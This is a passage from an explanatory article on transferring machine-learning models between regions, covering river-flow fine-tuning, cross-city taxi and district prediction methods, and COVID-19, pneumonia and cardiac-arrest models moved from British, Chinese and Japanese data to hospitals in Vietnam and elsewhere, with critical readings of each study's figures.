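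More basins got notably worse than notably better after fine-tuning. The mean score improved because scores in the basins with notable gains rose by 1.75 on average, mostly from extremely poor starting values. In the Hokitika River in New Zealand, for example, the original model consistently predicted too much water between floods, and fine-tuning corrected this. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds typically changed a basin's score by only about 0.02, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain most of the large losses.

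Pre-training also gave only a modest benefit in a typical basin. A network trained only on forecast weather had a median score of 0.645, compared with 0.663 for the two-stage version, which scored higher in 56% of basins. Repeating both stages with new seeds gave medians from 0.660 to 0.674, so the advantage was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The average advantage was larger, at 0.084, because pre-training mainly prevented very bad results.

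An agency responsible for one river can't rely on a global average when fine-tuning makes predictions worse in a fifth of basins. It can hold back part of the river's record, test the original and fine-tuned models on it, and keep the original unless fine-tuning clearly improves the predictions. Taccari and colleagues suggest selective fine-tuning as future work. The held-back record has to be long enough, because a single unusual year can easily favour the wrong model. A year has 365 daily readings, but one wet winter affects about a hundred of them in the same way.

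## Urban prediction: from well-measured cities to new ones

A taxi company that has just opened in a city may have only a few days of trip records there but years of records from other cities. It wants to predict how long rides will take and how many passengers each district will have in the next hour. City planners have a similar problem when they need to estimate income, population or emissions by district.

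In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues used seven facts about the place and time of a taxi ride to predict whether it would last more than 30 minutes. Their New York model lost 16.1 points of accuracy in Bogotá. DISDE attributed all of the loss to concept shift, meaning that rides with similar records had different chances of lasting more than 30 minutes in the two cities. Traffic speed, which wasn't recorded, is an obvious possible cause, though the study didn't test it. The result doesn't show that the two cities had the same mix of rides, because DISDE adds together two effects of the mix that can cancel out.

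The size of the drop depends on the model's settings. Across ten trained models, XGBoost averaged 86.5% in New York and 73.0% in Bogotá, a drop of 13.5 points. A support vector machine, an older and simpler method, was three points worse than XGBoost in New York but two points better in Bogotá. The New York model also lost more than five points in Mexico City and in Quito, again mainly because of concept shift.

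### Choosing which districts to learn from

A source city contains business centres, housing estates and industrial areas, and only some of these may resemble districts in the target city. In *Cross-City Transfer Learning for Deep Spatio-Temporal Prediction*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2018) matched each target district to one similar source district and used the pairs to guide the transfer. Their method, RegionTrans, predicted crowd movement with up to 10.7% less error than fine-tuning.

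Jin, Chen and Yang (2022) instead gave every source district a weight in *Selective Cross-City Transfer Learning for Traffic Prediction*. They had noticed that training longer on Chicago taxi data kept reducing the error in Chicago, while the error in Washington after fine-tuning stayed level or rose. Their method, CrossTReS, tries to exclude what the model learns from Chicago that doesn't help in Washington.

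They divided each city into one-kilometre squares and predicted the next hour's taxi pickups and drop-offs in each square from the previous six hours. The source cities, New York and Chicago, each had eight months of training data, while the target, Washington, had 30, seven or three days.

CrossTReS first computes features for every square in both cities. It links squares that are neighbours, share a highway, contain similar kinds of places (such as shops, offices or housing), or have similar patterns of arriving or departing trips. A network turns these links into 64 numbers per square. Training gives these numbers similar distributions in the two cities and enables one classifier to recognise the type of link between two squares in either city.

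A second, small network transforms the features before the method compares them. With φᵣ for the transformed features of source square r, and φ̄ for their average over all target squares, the weight is

λᵣ = max(tanh(φᵣ · φ̄), 0),

which lies between 0 and 1. Because the comparison is with the target city's average, each source square gets a single weight for the whole of Washington.

The weights then have to reflect whether a square actually helps. CrossTReS finds this out by rehearsing the transfer:

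1. Train the prediction model for three steps on the source squares, using the current weights.
2. Fine-tune it for one step on target data.
3. Measure its error on another batch of target data.
4. Adjust the two feature networks so that the weights they produce would have made this error smaller.

A simplified version with one source step and no fine-tuning shows what moves a weight. Let gᵣ be the gradient of the error in source square r, g_T the gradient of the target error, and α the step size. The source step changes the model's parameters by −α Σ λᵣgᵣ, so raising λᵣ slightly changes the target error at a rate of about

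−α gᵣ · g_T.

CrossTReS raises a source square's weight when the model change that improves predictions in that square also improves them in the target. It updates the weights repeatedly during source training, and after each update it trains the prediction model with the new weights for one pass through the source data. It then fine-tunes the model on the target data as usual.

### What three days of records can reveal

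The gradient g_T is noisy because it comes from the few target records. Three days in Washington provide about 30,000 hourly counts, but a rainstorm or a big event affects hundreds of squares at once. The study's split counts back from the end of 2016, and the three days it selects include no Saturday or Sunday. They therefore can't show the difference Jin and colleagues give as an example, that industrial areas are busiest on weekdays and business centres at weekends.

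Suppose training on one source square lowers the target error by 1% on an average day, but the effect varies between days with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over three independent days, the standard error is 1.7 points, so noise would make the square appear harmful 28% of the time, compared with about 3% over 30 days. CrossTReS reduces the problem by computing weights from features, so similar squares get similar weights and data from one helps estimate the weights of the others.

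Jin and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and found little variation. With New York as the source and three days of Washington taxi data, the RMSE was 4.33, with a standard deviation of 0.04. But every run used the same three days, so the repetitions measure randomness in training and not how the weights would change with a different three days. They also tuned the method's settings on two further months of Washington data, which a city with only three days of records wouldn't have.

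The table shows errors for Washington taxis with New York as the source. MAE (mean absolute error) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign.

| Method | RMSE, 30 days | RMSE, 3 days | MAE, 30 days | MAE, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, Washington only | 5.18 | 5.20 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Neural network, Washington only | 4.85 | 6.83 | 2.09 | 3.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.21 | 4.68 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
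| RegionTrans | 4.11 | 4.78 | 1.47 | 1.81 |
| CrossTReS | 3.89 | 4.33 | 1.38 | 1.58 |

With three days of Washington data, ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained on New York cut RMSE by 32% compared with training the same network on the Washington data alone. Choosing among source squares cut it by another 7%, so most of the benefit came from using New York data at all.

However, a neural network trained on three days of data is a weak baseline. ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series, had less than half its MAE. CrossTReS reduced the MAE by 59% relative to the network but by only 13% relative to ARIMA. With Chicago as the source, RegionTrans had an MAE of 1.91, which was worse than that of ARIMA, a target-only model, although RegionTrans had the lower RMSE. ARIMA could also have been a stronger baseline, because the version in the study looks back only six hours and has no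 daily cycle, so it can't use yesterday's rush hour to predict today's.

CrossTReS also depends on good descriptions of the districts. In Hong Kong, where data on shops and other places were sparse, it beat the other transfer methods by at most about 3%. With seven days of local data, its RMSE was 8% lower than that of the network trained on Hong Kong alone. In Washington, the corresponding reduction was about 30%.

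### Matching districts when there are no local labels

In *SCOT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a target city with no labels. They use one month of taxi trips to predict GDP, population and carbon dioxide emissions for districts bounded by roads. Xi'an has 1,306 such districts, Beijing 1,311 and Chengdu 1,056, with no given correspondence between districts in different cities.

SCOT gives each district an embedding of 128 numbers and trains it to predict where taxi trips from that district go. The prediction depends on the dot products of pairs of embeddings. Applying the same rotation to all of a city's embeddings leaves these products unchanged, so two cities can have equally good embeddings that point in unrelated directions. A GDP model fitted to one city's embeddings would give meaningless predictions on the other's.

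To make the embeddings comparable, SCOT uses optimal transport to match the districts at the lowest total cost. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between the embeddings of source district i and target district j, after scaling them all to the same length. The method looks for amounts Pᵢⱼ that minimise

Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ(log Pᵢⱼ − 1).

Each of the n source districts must send out exactly 1/n of the total, and each of the m target districts must receive exactly 1/m. These limits prevent a few target districts from receiving all the matches.

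Here is a small invented case. The source city has a business district A, a mixed district B and a residential district C. The target city has districts D and E. The distances are:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.3 |

If every source district went to its nearest partner, A and B would both go to D, giving D two thirds of the total when it may receive only half. Sending some of B to E meets this limit with the least added distance, since B is only 0.2 further from E than from D, while A is 0.8 further. Without the second term in the formula, B splits evenly between D and E, while A goes entirely to D and C entirely to E.

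The second term, the entropy term, spreads the matches out. It makes the solution change smoothly with the embeddings, which a network needs in order to learn from it. It also makes the solution quick to compute. Sinkhorn's algorithm computes it from a table with exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) in each cell. The algorithm rescales the rows to their required totals, then the columns, and repeats until both are right. With ε = 0.15, the value SCOT uses, the first rescaling of the rows sends 79% of B to D. D then has 60% of the total, so later rounds lower the 79% to 52%.

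The table shows how ε affects the result. In the last two rows, A, B and C have assumed GDPs of 10, 6 and 2, and D and E each get the average GDP of their partners, weighted by the amounts received.

| | No entropy term | ε = 0.15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A going to D | 100% | 98% | 67% |
| Share of B going to D | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Share of C going to D | 0% | 0.1% | 29% |
| GDP copied to D | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
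| GDP copied to E | 3.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

A large ε blurs the difference between D and E. For any ε, the copied figures average 6, as in the source city. If the target city is much poorer, they will be too high by a constant amount, like the Nigerian maize predictions. The fixed limits also assume that both cities have a similar mix of districts. If D and E were both business districts, the residential district C would still have to be matched to at least one of them.

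SCOT pulls the embeddings of matched districts together during training instead of copying outcomes between them. It then fits a ridge regression to the source districts' embeddings and outcomes and applies it to the target. But close alignment still pulls the average prediction toward the source average, as it does for crop yields.

Training also uses a contrastive term, which makes each source district more similar to its partners than to other target districts, and a cycle term, which penalises the network if mapping a source district to the target city and back doesn't return it to where it started. When Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive term, the weight from every Xi'an district spread almost evenly over Beijing. In the full method, 80% of a Xi'an district's weight went to an average of 76 of the 1,311 Beijing districts. Removing the transport cost worsened predictions the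 most.

Relaxing the fixed limits, which might have helped if the cities' mixes differed, raised the error for GDP in Beijing from 115 to between 137 and 145. Replacing either the network that computes the embeddings or the ridge regression changed errors by only a few per cent.

### How SCOT compares with a local model

The comparison methods included CrossTReS, CoRE, adversarial alignment, and a simpler way of matching the two distributions. CoRE aligns cities as a whole and district by district. CrossTReS was at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn its weights from target labels.

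The table gives the MAE averaged over four runs. The single source is Xi'an when the target is Beijing, and Beijing when the target is Xi'an. The last column is for a model trained and tested within the target city.

| Target and outcome | No alignment | Best rival | SCOT, one source | SCOT, two sources | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, GDP | 276 | 160 | 120 | 110 | 95 |
| Beijing, population | 959 | 597 | 527 | 533 | 531 |
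| Beijing, CO₂ | 278 | 170 | 149 | 146 | 155 |
| Xi'an, GDP | 220 | 163 | 160 | 154 | 155 |
| Xi'an, population | 976 | 500 | 450 | 468 | 467 |
| Xi'an, CO₂ | 277 | 141 | 128 | 134 | 130 |

SCOT outperformed the other transfer methods everywhere, but its lead over the next best ranged from 25% for GDP in Beijing to less than 2% for GDP in Xi'an. The local model was clearly better than SCOT for GDP in Beijing. For population and emissions, SCOT with one source had slightly lower errors than the local model, even though it used no local labels.

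That result is surprisingly good, and it may have more to do with the local model than with transfer. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers divided districts between training and testing for the local models. It also doesn't report the error from predicting the city's average everywhere, so we can't tell how much of the variation any of these models explains.

SCOT's mean absolute percentage error for population in Xi'an is 1.73, which is probably a ratio, meaning 173%. If it meant 1.73%, an average error of 450 people would imply about 26,000 people per district and 34 million in a city of about 13 million. Predicting zero for every district would give an error of 100%. Overestimates in nearly empty districts raise this measure sharply, so the predictions may still be useful for the rest of the city, but they are probably not accurate enough to replace a survey.

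### Combining several source cities

SCOT matches both source cities and the target to a shared set of 32 prototypes, artificial districts that it learns during training, rather than matching each source to the target separately. Separate matchings can conflict, because a Beijing district and a Chengdu district with very different outcomes may both be matched to the same part of Xi'an. Prototypes that resemble the target's districts get a larger share of the matches, which concentrates the source districts around those types. A single regression then learns from all the labelled source districts.

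The prototypes lowered the average error for GDP in Beijing to 110, from 141 with separate matchings. Giving all prototypes equal shares, regardless of the target, raised the error for GDP in Xi'an from 154 to 186.

The benefit of a second source is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that two sources gave a lower MAE than the best single source in eight of nine comparisons. In the four-run averages above, however, one source did better in three of the six rows. The largest of these differences, for population in Xi'an, is about as large as the variation between runs. Adding New York as a third source lowered the population error by about 2% in both Beijing and Xi'an.

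Without target labels, combining sources is still a reasonable default, as it was for the farming regions. The researchers also suggest using the difference in how the two sources fit the prototypes as a warning sign that needs no labels. This difference was largest for Xi'an, where combining sources helped least in their comparison, but three target cities are too few to establish a rule.

### Do similar districts have similar outcomes?

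All of these methods rely on districts with similar features having similar outcomes. The theoretical argument for SCOT assumes it outright. Let h be the source-trained model and g the true rule linking embeddings to outcomes. If the error |h − g| can change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, then two matched districts can differ in error by at most L times their distance. Averaging over all matches gives

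target error ≤ source error + L × average distance between matched districts.

This uses the same g in both cities. If the target city has a different rule, the right-hand side needs another term, equal to the average gap between the two rules over the target's districts. Better matching doesn't reduce that gap.

The evidence in the papers is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues grouped districts by their matches and compared the groups' main urban functions, which SCOT had not seen in training. About 63% of the matched total was between groups with the same main function, compared with 49% by chance. The matches are therefore meaningful, but two business districts can still have very different GDPs.

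Jin and colleagues came closer to testing outcomes when they checked whether their features could predict how busy a square was. But they ranked squares only against others in the same city, so the test can't detect how much busier one city is than another. A square in the busiest quarter of Washington's squares counted as equal to one in the busiest quarter of New York's, even if the New York square had many more taxis.

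SCOT's simulated cities don't test the assumption either, because the same rule generates the outcomes in both cities. Even with that shared rule, SCOT's advantage over simple distribution matching shrank from 9% to 2% as the researchers made the cities' features less alike.

The real outcomes may also make transfer unusually easy. They come from public gridded maps of the country, and makers of such maps often estimate local figures by spreading official totals according to measures such as night-time light. If these maps were made this way, one formula would have produced the outcomes in all three Chinese cities, and concept shift between them would be smaller than between separately surveyed cities.

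Transfers involving New York are a harder test. SCOT's population error was 667 when transferring from New York to Beijing and 598 from New York to Xi'an. Both errors are more than a quarter higher than those of the local models, although SCOT again beat every other transfer method.

The cities in these studies are also poor stand-ins for places that lack data. *Traffic Prediction with Transfer Learning* (2023) explains that its experiments used three large cities because scoring required true values, and that the results may not hold for transfer from large cities to small ones. A small city could check the assumption by surveying 20 randomly chosen districts and comparing their outcomes with the model's predictions. If the errors were all in the same direction, it could correct the level, as with the maize yields. If they were large in both directions, the matching would be in doubt.

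## COVID-19 triage: from British to Vietnamese hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to decide where to put new patients before their test results came back. Researchers at the University of Oxford built models that use routine blood tests and vital signs to estimate whether a patient has the disease. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues tested these models at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi (*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, 2024).

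The training data came from Oxford's hospitals and included 701 first-wave patients who had tested positive for COVID-19. The researchers matched each by age with 20 patients from before the pandemic, who could not have had the disease. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and a small neural network on the 14 measurements available in both countries, such as temperature, breathing rate and white cell count.

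They set a threshold score above which the model flags a patient. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85%, which means flagging 85% of the patients who have COVID-19. Specificity is the share of patients without COVID-19 whom the model does not flag.

| Test hospitals | Patients | With COVID-19 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.76 to 0.78 |
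| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 |

The British ranges cover all three models. The Vietnamese figures are for the neural network, which performed best there. In Hanoi it flagged 83% of the patients with COVID-19 and 84% of those without, so being flagged did not indicate whether a patient had the disease. In Ho Chi Minh City the figures were 91% and 86%.

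### Prevalence and case mix

The countries differ most obviously in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. This difference alone can't explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

If prevalence were all that differed, the shift would be pure label shift, and a simple formula would correct the predicted risks:

odds in the target = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the target / odds of disease in the source).

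In the Oxford training data the odds were 1 to 20, and in Ho Chi Minh City they were about 3 to 1, so every patient's predicted odds would go up by a factor of 59. A predicted risk of 5% would become about 76%. The factor is the same for everyone, so the AUROC would still be 0.577.

Case mix is a better explanation. British emergency departments admit people with all sorts of problems, while the Vietnamese data came from intensive care units, where patients without COVID-19 typically had other infections. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

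Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of COVID-19 patients breathe fast, as do 65% of patients with other serious infections and 20% of everyone else. Fast breathing alone then gives an AUROC of 0.73 at a hospital where one in ten patients without COVID-19 has another serious infection, but 0.53 at a hospital where all of them do. COVID-19 affects breathing in the same way at both hospitals, but at the second, fast breathing barely distinguishes it from the other illnesses. The type of illness among patients without COVID-19 acts as an unrecorded variable and produces concept shift.

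Measurement may have differed too. A companion study, *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024), suggests that busy staff in Ho Chi Minh City may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. The hospital also used non-digital armpit thermometers. One haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data, 11 grams per litre, is so low that someone may have entered it in the wrong unit. All the positive training cases date from the first half of 2020, while the Vietnamese records run to December 2022, after vaccines and new variants had appeared. Neither study measures how much each of these differences contributed.

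The companion study also gives a reason not to attribute everything to severity. In poorer countries, intensive care is often the only place where a patient can get oxygen or a drip, so intensive care patients there may be less ill than those in a British unit.

Prevalence affects how useful a negative result is. In Britain, more than 94% of the patients the models cleared were free of COVID-19, but so were 88% to 96% of all patients. In Ho Chi Minh City, the published rates imply that only about a third of the patients the network cleared were free of the disease, so a hospital that moved them to an ordinary ward would have been sending mostly infected people there.

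### What the Oxford model adds to local labels

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the Oxford network at each Vietnamese hospital on the earliest 20% of patients, 364 in Ho Chi Minh City and 322 in Hanoi, and used the next 20% to set a threshold. For comparison, they trained the same type of network from scratch on the same patients. They tested each network on the remaining 60% of its own hospital's patients and on all the patients of the other hospital.

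| Network | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City (95% interval) | AUROC in Hanoi (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, unchanged | 0.577 (0.551–0.604) | 0.515 (0.491–0.541) |
| Ho Chi Minh City labels only | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | 0.639 (0.615–0.663) |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 (0.654–0.756) | 0.653 (0.627–0.677) |
| Hanoi labels only | 0.608 (0.585–0.634) | 0.662 (0.604–0.717) |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 (0.599–0.712) | 0.650 (0.623–0.675) |

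The figures in the last row may be swapped. A network's interval should be wider at its own hospital, where fewer patients are left for testing, but in this row the wider interval is for the other hospital. If so, the network fine-tuned in Hanoi would score 0.656 there, still slightly below the 0.662 from Hanoi labels alone.

Most of the improvement came from the local labels. On the last 60% of patients in Ho Chi Minh City, the unchanged Oxford network scored 0.562. Training on local labels alone raised this to 0.664, and starting from the Oxford weights added another 0.043. In Hanoi, local labels raised the score from 0.489 to 0.662, and the Oxford weights added nothing.

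The intervals for fine-tuning and local training overlap at both hospitals, but this doesn't prove that the models are equally good. Both were tested on the same patients, so an unusually difficult set would lower both scores together. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled the test patients and counted how often one model beat the other. The difference was significant in Ho Chi Minh City (p = 0.01) but not in Hanoi (p = 0.458).

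Even the result in Ho Chi Minh City depends on a single set of 364 training patients, and resampling the test patients doesn't show how the result would change with a different training set. Fine-tuning was ahead in three of the table's four comparisons, and its average lead across all four was 0.023. There is strong evidence that either use of local labels beats the unchanged Oxford network. It is plausible, but much less certain, that the Oxford weights help a hospital that already has a few hundred labels.

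The local baseline was also fairly weak. A neural network can easily overfit a few hundred records, and the study didn't include logistic regression or XGBoost models trained on local labels. A better local model might have erased the advantage of fine-tuning, and a smaller local sample might have increased it.

None of these models would be very useful for triage. The networks trained only in Ho Chi Minh City flagged about 85% of the patients with COVID-19, but also 63% to 70% of those without it.

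### Filling in the missing blood tests

The British hospitals recorded 11 measurements that the Vietnamese registry lacked, including counts of different white blood cells. In Britain, adding them to the model raised AUROC by up to 0.10. Yang and colleagues tried to fill in these values for the Vietnamese patients so they could use the larger model.

For each Vietnamese patient, they looked for the most similar British patients on the 14 shared measurements and filled in the missing measurements with a weighted average of those patients' values. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the results are plausible because they always lie within the range of real patients' values.

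The filled-in values helped very little. With them, the unchanged Oxford network's score rose from 0.577 to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.515 to 0.522 in Hanoi, but only the Ho Chi Minh City gain was significant. After fine-tuning, they added 0.01 to 0.03, which was within the range of chance.

This is unsurprising because the filled-in values add no new information about the patient. They depend only on the 14 measurements the model already has and on how those relate to the missing ones in British patients. If COVID-19 has changed a patient's white cells in a way that the 14 measurements don't reflect, the blended values can't reflect it either. About 94% of the British patients available for matching didn't have COVID-19, so the blended values may mostly describe people without it. Real blood tests on some of the Vietnamese patients would be more useful.

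### When a new threshold is enough

Changing only the threshold, a hospital's simplest option, would not help the Oxford network in Hanoi because the model ranks patients there no better than chance. Any threshold would flag the same share of patients with and without COVID-19. To clear 80% of the patients without the disease, the hospital would have to miss about 80% of those with it.

A model can also rank patients well but give the wrong probabilities. In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) trained a pneumonia-detection network on 5,824 chest X-rays of children from Guangzhou, China, then applied it unchanged in Bangladesh and Vietnam.

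| Test images | AUROC | Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% |

The model's ranking got worse but was still far better than chance, while its threshold failed almost completely. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by a medical-imaging company, gives the threshold as a probability of 0.9999728, or odds of about 37,000 to 1. A looser threshold, also chosen on Chinese data, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only 15.9% in Vietnam, so the extreme threshold worsened the failure but was not its only cause.

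Nazim-E-Alam recalibrated the model with 163 labelled images from Bangladesh, using Platt scaling. This fits just two numbers, a and b, to turn the model's score s into a new probability:

P(pneumonia) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

This leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive. On held-out images, sensitivity rose to 88.3%. Specificity was only 47.9%, and the model flagged 78.5% of the children.

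The three figures together imply that about 73% of these children had pneumonia, so many alerts were to be expected, and roughly 82% of them were correct. The model's ranking of the children is still a problem, because with an AUROC of 0.798 no threshold can give both high sensitivity and high specificity. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit 200 times with different sets of 163 labels, sensitivity recovered reliably but specificity varied a lot. Each set would contain only about 44 children without pneumonia, which is very few for choosing a cutoff.

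According to PYCAD, the network ranked patients no better after its last part was updated with 326 labels than after Platt scaling. A test on only the background of the Bangladeshi images, without the lungs, still gave an AUROC of 0.719. Some of the transfer's apparent success may therefore come from how the images were taken.

Thresholds can also fail in different directions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 1%, although its AUROC for that finding stayed above 0.82. The other network's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 50% to 70%. A hospital would need to check the threshold for each finding separately.

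In Hanoi, the average AUROC rose, from 0.83 to 0.89 for one of the networks. The researchers attribute this to better labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Vietnamese labels while software had extracted the American ones from written reports. So a score can rise in a new region without the model improving.

Many transfers fall between these cases. *CalibCause* (2026) grades eye damage from diabetes and measures agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model scored 0.524 on images from a collection left out of its training, while a model trained on that collection scored 0.746. Refitting the four cutoffs between grades with 200 local labels raised the score to 0.597, closing about a third of the gap. Closing the rest would require changes to the model itself or more training images.

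### Training on both countries at once

Hospitals can also pool their records from the start instead of adapting a finished model. In the companion study, Yang and colleagues trained on 42,385 records with 19 measurements each. The hospital in Ho Chi Minh City supplied 1,092 of these records (2.6%), and four groups of British hospitals supplied the rest.

If hospital r has n_r of the n records and an average loss of L_r, ordinary training minimises

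L = Σ (n_r / n) L_r.

The Vietnamese hospital's loss has a weight of 0.026 in the total loss. A change to the model that lowers the British loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the total even if it raises the Vietnamese loss by up to about 0.38. The merged food survey has the same problem.

The imbalance is worst for patients without COVID-19. The Vietnamese hospital supplied roughly 28% of the positive records but less than 1% of the negative ones. Its patients' breathing rates and temperatures were also very different from the British ones, so a model can often recognise a Vietnamese record. Since three in four of those records are positive, the model can reduce its loss by predicting COVID-19 whenever a record looks Vietnamese, but this doesn't help it tell which patients within the Vietnamese hospital have the disease.

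One remedy is to multiply each record's loss by 1/n_r, so that every hospital counts equally. The companion study used a more elaborate method from Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The network sees one patient at a time, answers "COVID" or "not COVID", and receives

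r = +λ_hospital if the answer is right, and r = −λ_status if it is wrong.

Here λ_hospital is inversely proportional to the number of training records from the patient's hospital, and λ_status to the number of records with the patient's true COVID-19 status. If each set of weights is scaled to unit length, the reward for a correct answer is 0.54 for a patient in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.03 for one in Portsmouth. The penalty is 1.00 for missing a case of COVID-19 and 0.07 for a false alarm. Because the method gives more weight to smaller datasets regardless of country, the largest reward, 0.83, is for patients in Bedfordshire, which had even fewer records than the Vietnamese hospital.

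The network Q estimates the total reward that follows from each answer. Training minimises

Σ (y − Q(patient, answer))², where y = r + 0.1 × (estimated value of the best answer for the next patient).

A missed case of COVID-19 ends the sequence, and y then equals r. This rule artificially makes later rewards depend on the current answer, which in reality does not affect the next patient.

Leaving later rewards aside, the best answer is "COVID" when the odds of the disease exceed

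(λ_hospital + λ_negative) / (λ_hospital + λ_positive).

With the weights above, this means a risk of about 9% in Portsmouth and 28% in Ho Chi Minh City. The method thus sets a higher threshold for small hospitals, to the extent that the measurements reveal which hospital a patient is in. Setting local thresholds would achieve part of the same effect.

Yang and colleagues argue that reweighting an ordinary loss isn't enough, because errors summed over a batch of patients still pull the model toward the majority. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because their own method also sums errors over batches. In British data, their method did make sensitivity more even across hospitals than a reweighted neural network did, with a standard deviation of 0.010 against 0.033. But reweighted XGBoost came close, at 0.014, and had a higher AUROC than their method (0.901 against 0.879).

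### What balancing achieved in Ho Chi Minh City

The table shows the joint models' results on 364 Vietnamese test patients. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Flagged, of 276 with COVID-19 | Cleared, of 88 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.836 (0.796–0.873) | 273 | 14 |
| Neural network | 0.723 (0.672–0.770) | 268 | 15 |
| Neural network without temperature | 0.768 (0.721–0.809) | 264 | 19 |
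| Balanced by rewards | 0.781 (0.734–0.824) | 260 | 21 |
| Adversarial | 0.757 (0.711–0.802) | 259 | 20 |

Balancing improved the neural network's ranking from 0.723 to 0.781 and lowered its AUROC over all five sites only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.858. But its decisions barely improved, since it correctly cleared six more patients than the ordinary network but missed eight more cases of COVID-19. Leaving out temperature, which the hospitals measured differently, gave nearly the same result. The adversarial model, which is trained against a classifier that predicts the hospital, did no better.

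XGBoost without balancing ranked the Vietnamese patients most accurately, with an AUROC of 0.836, yet it cleared only 14 of the 88 patients without COVID-19. A new threshold should help in this situation. The researchers had set one threshold for all five sites, using validation records of which only 1.1% were Vietnamese. If the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, this AUROC corresponds to a specificity of about 54% at 90% sensitivity. With a local threshold, XGBoost would then clear about 48 of the 88 patients, and the balanced network would clear about 38 by the same calculation. The companion study recommends looking into local thresholds but didn't test them.

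These scores aren't comparable with those from fine-tuning, because the joint models had three times as many Vietnamese training records and some different measurements, and a random split put patients from the same period in both training and test data. The gap of 0.113 between XGBoost and the neural network still suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the method of transfer. Neither study trained XGBoost on the 1,092 Vietnamese records alone, so it is unknown whether adding the 41,293 British records improved the results.

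## Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest: from Japan to Vietnam

Researchers who wanted to predict recovery after cardiac arrest in Vietnam had data on 243 patients, whereas each Vietnamese hospital in the COVID-19 study had more than 1,500. Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die or are left with brain damage, so very few of the 243 probably recovered well.

In the preprint *Leveraging AI and Transfer Learning to Enhance Outcome Prediction*, researchers adapted a model trained on a large Japanese cohort for Vietnam and Singapore. The model predicts a patient's neurological outcome, or how well the brain recovers. To adapt it, they used records from the Pan-Asian Resuscitation Outcomes Study (PAROS), a registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital. The Japanese cohort had 46,918 patients, according to *AI tools improve diagnostics and patient outcome prediction in resource-limited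 healthcare settings* (2026), a press release from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in November 2025 and an author correction in February 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

| Target | Patients | AUROC of the Japanese model (95% interval) | AUROC after adaptation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 243 | 0.467 (0.141–0.785) | 0.807 (0.626–0.948) |
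| Singapore | 15,916 | 0.945 (0.929–0.958) | 0.955 (0.940–0.967) |

Duke-NUS said the adapted Vietnamese model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients "about 80 per cent of the time", and Computer Weekly reported "a huge improvement in diagnostic accuracy". But the 80% is the AUROC, not the accuracy. It means that if we pick one patient who recovered well and one who did not, the model ranks them correctly about 80% of the time. Accuracy can be very different. If 5% of patients recover well, predicting a poor outcome for everyone is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

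### A handful of recoveries

For each patient who recovered well, we can calculate the share of patients with poor outcomes whom the model ranked lower. The AUROC is the average of these shares. If a test set has four patients who recovered well, with shares of 90%, 60%, 30% and 7%, the AUROC is 0.47. Changing the last share to 87% would raise the AUROC to 0.67.

The width of the Vietnamese interval gives a rough idea of the number of recoveries. For a measured AUROC of A, the squared standard error is at most A(1 − A)/m, where m is the size of the smaller outcome group, here presumably the patients who recovered well. An interval from 0.141 to 0.785 implies a standard error of about 0.16, so m was probably no more than nine or ten. Under a common approximation for the standard error, this interval suggests about three recoveries and the adapted model's interval suggests about ten. The test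 set may also have been much smaller than 243 patients, because some were needed to adapt the model.

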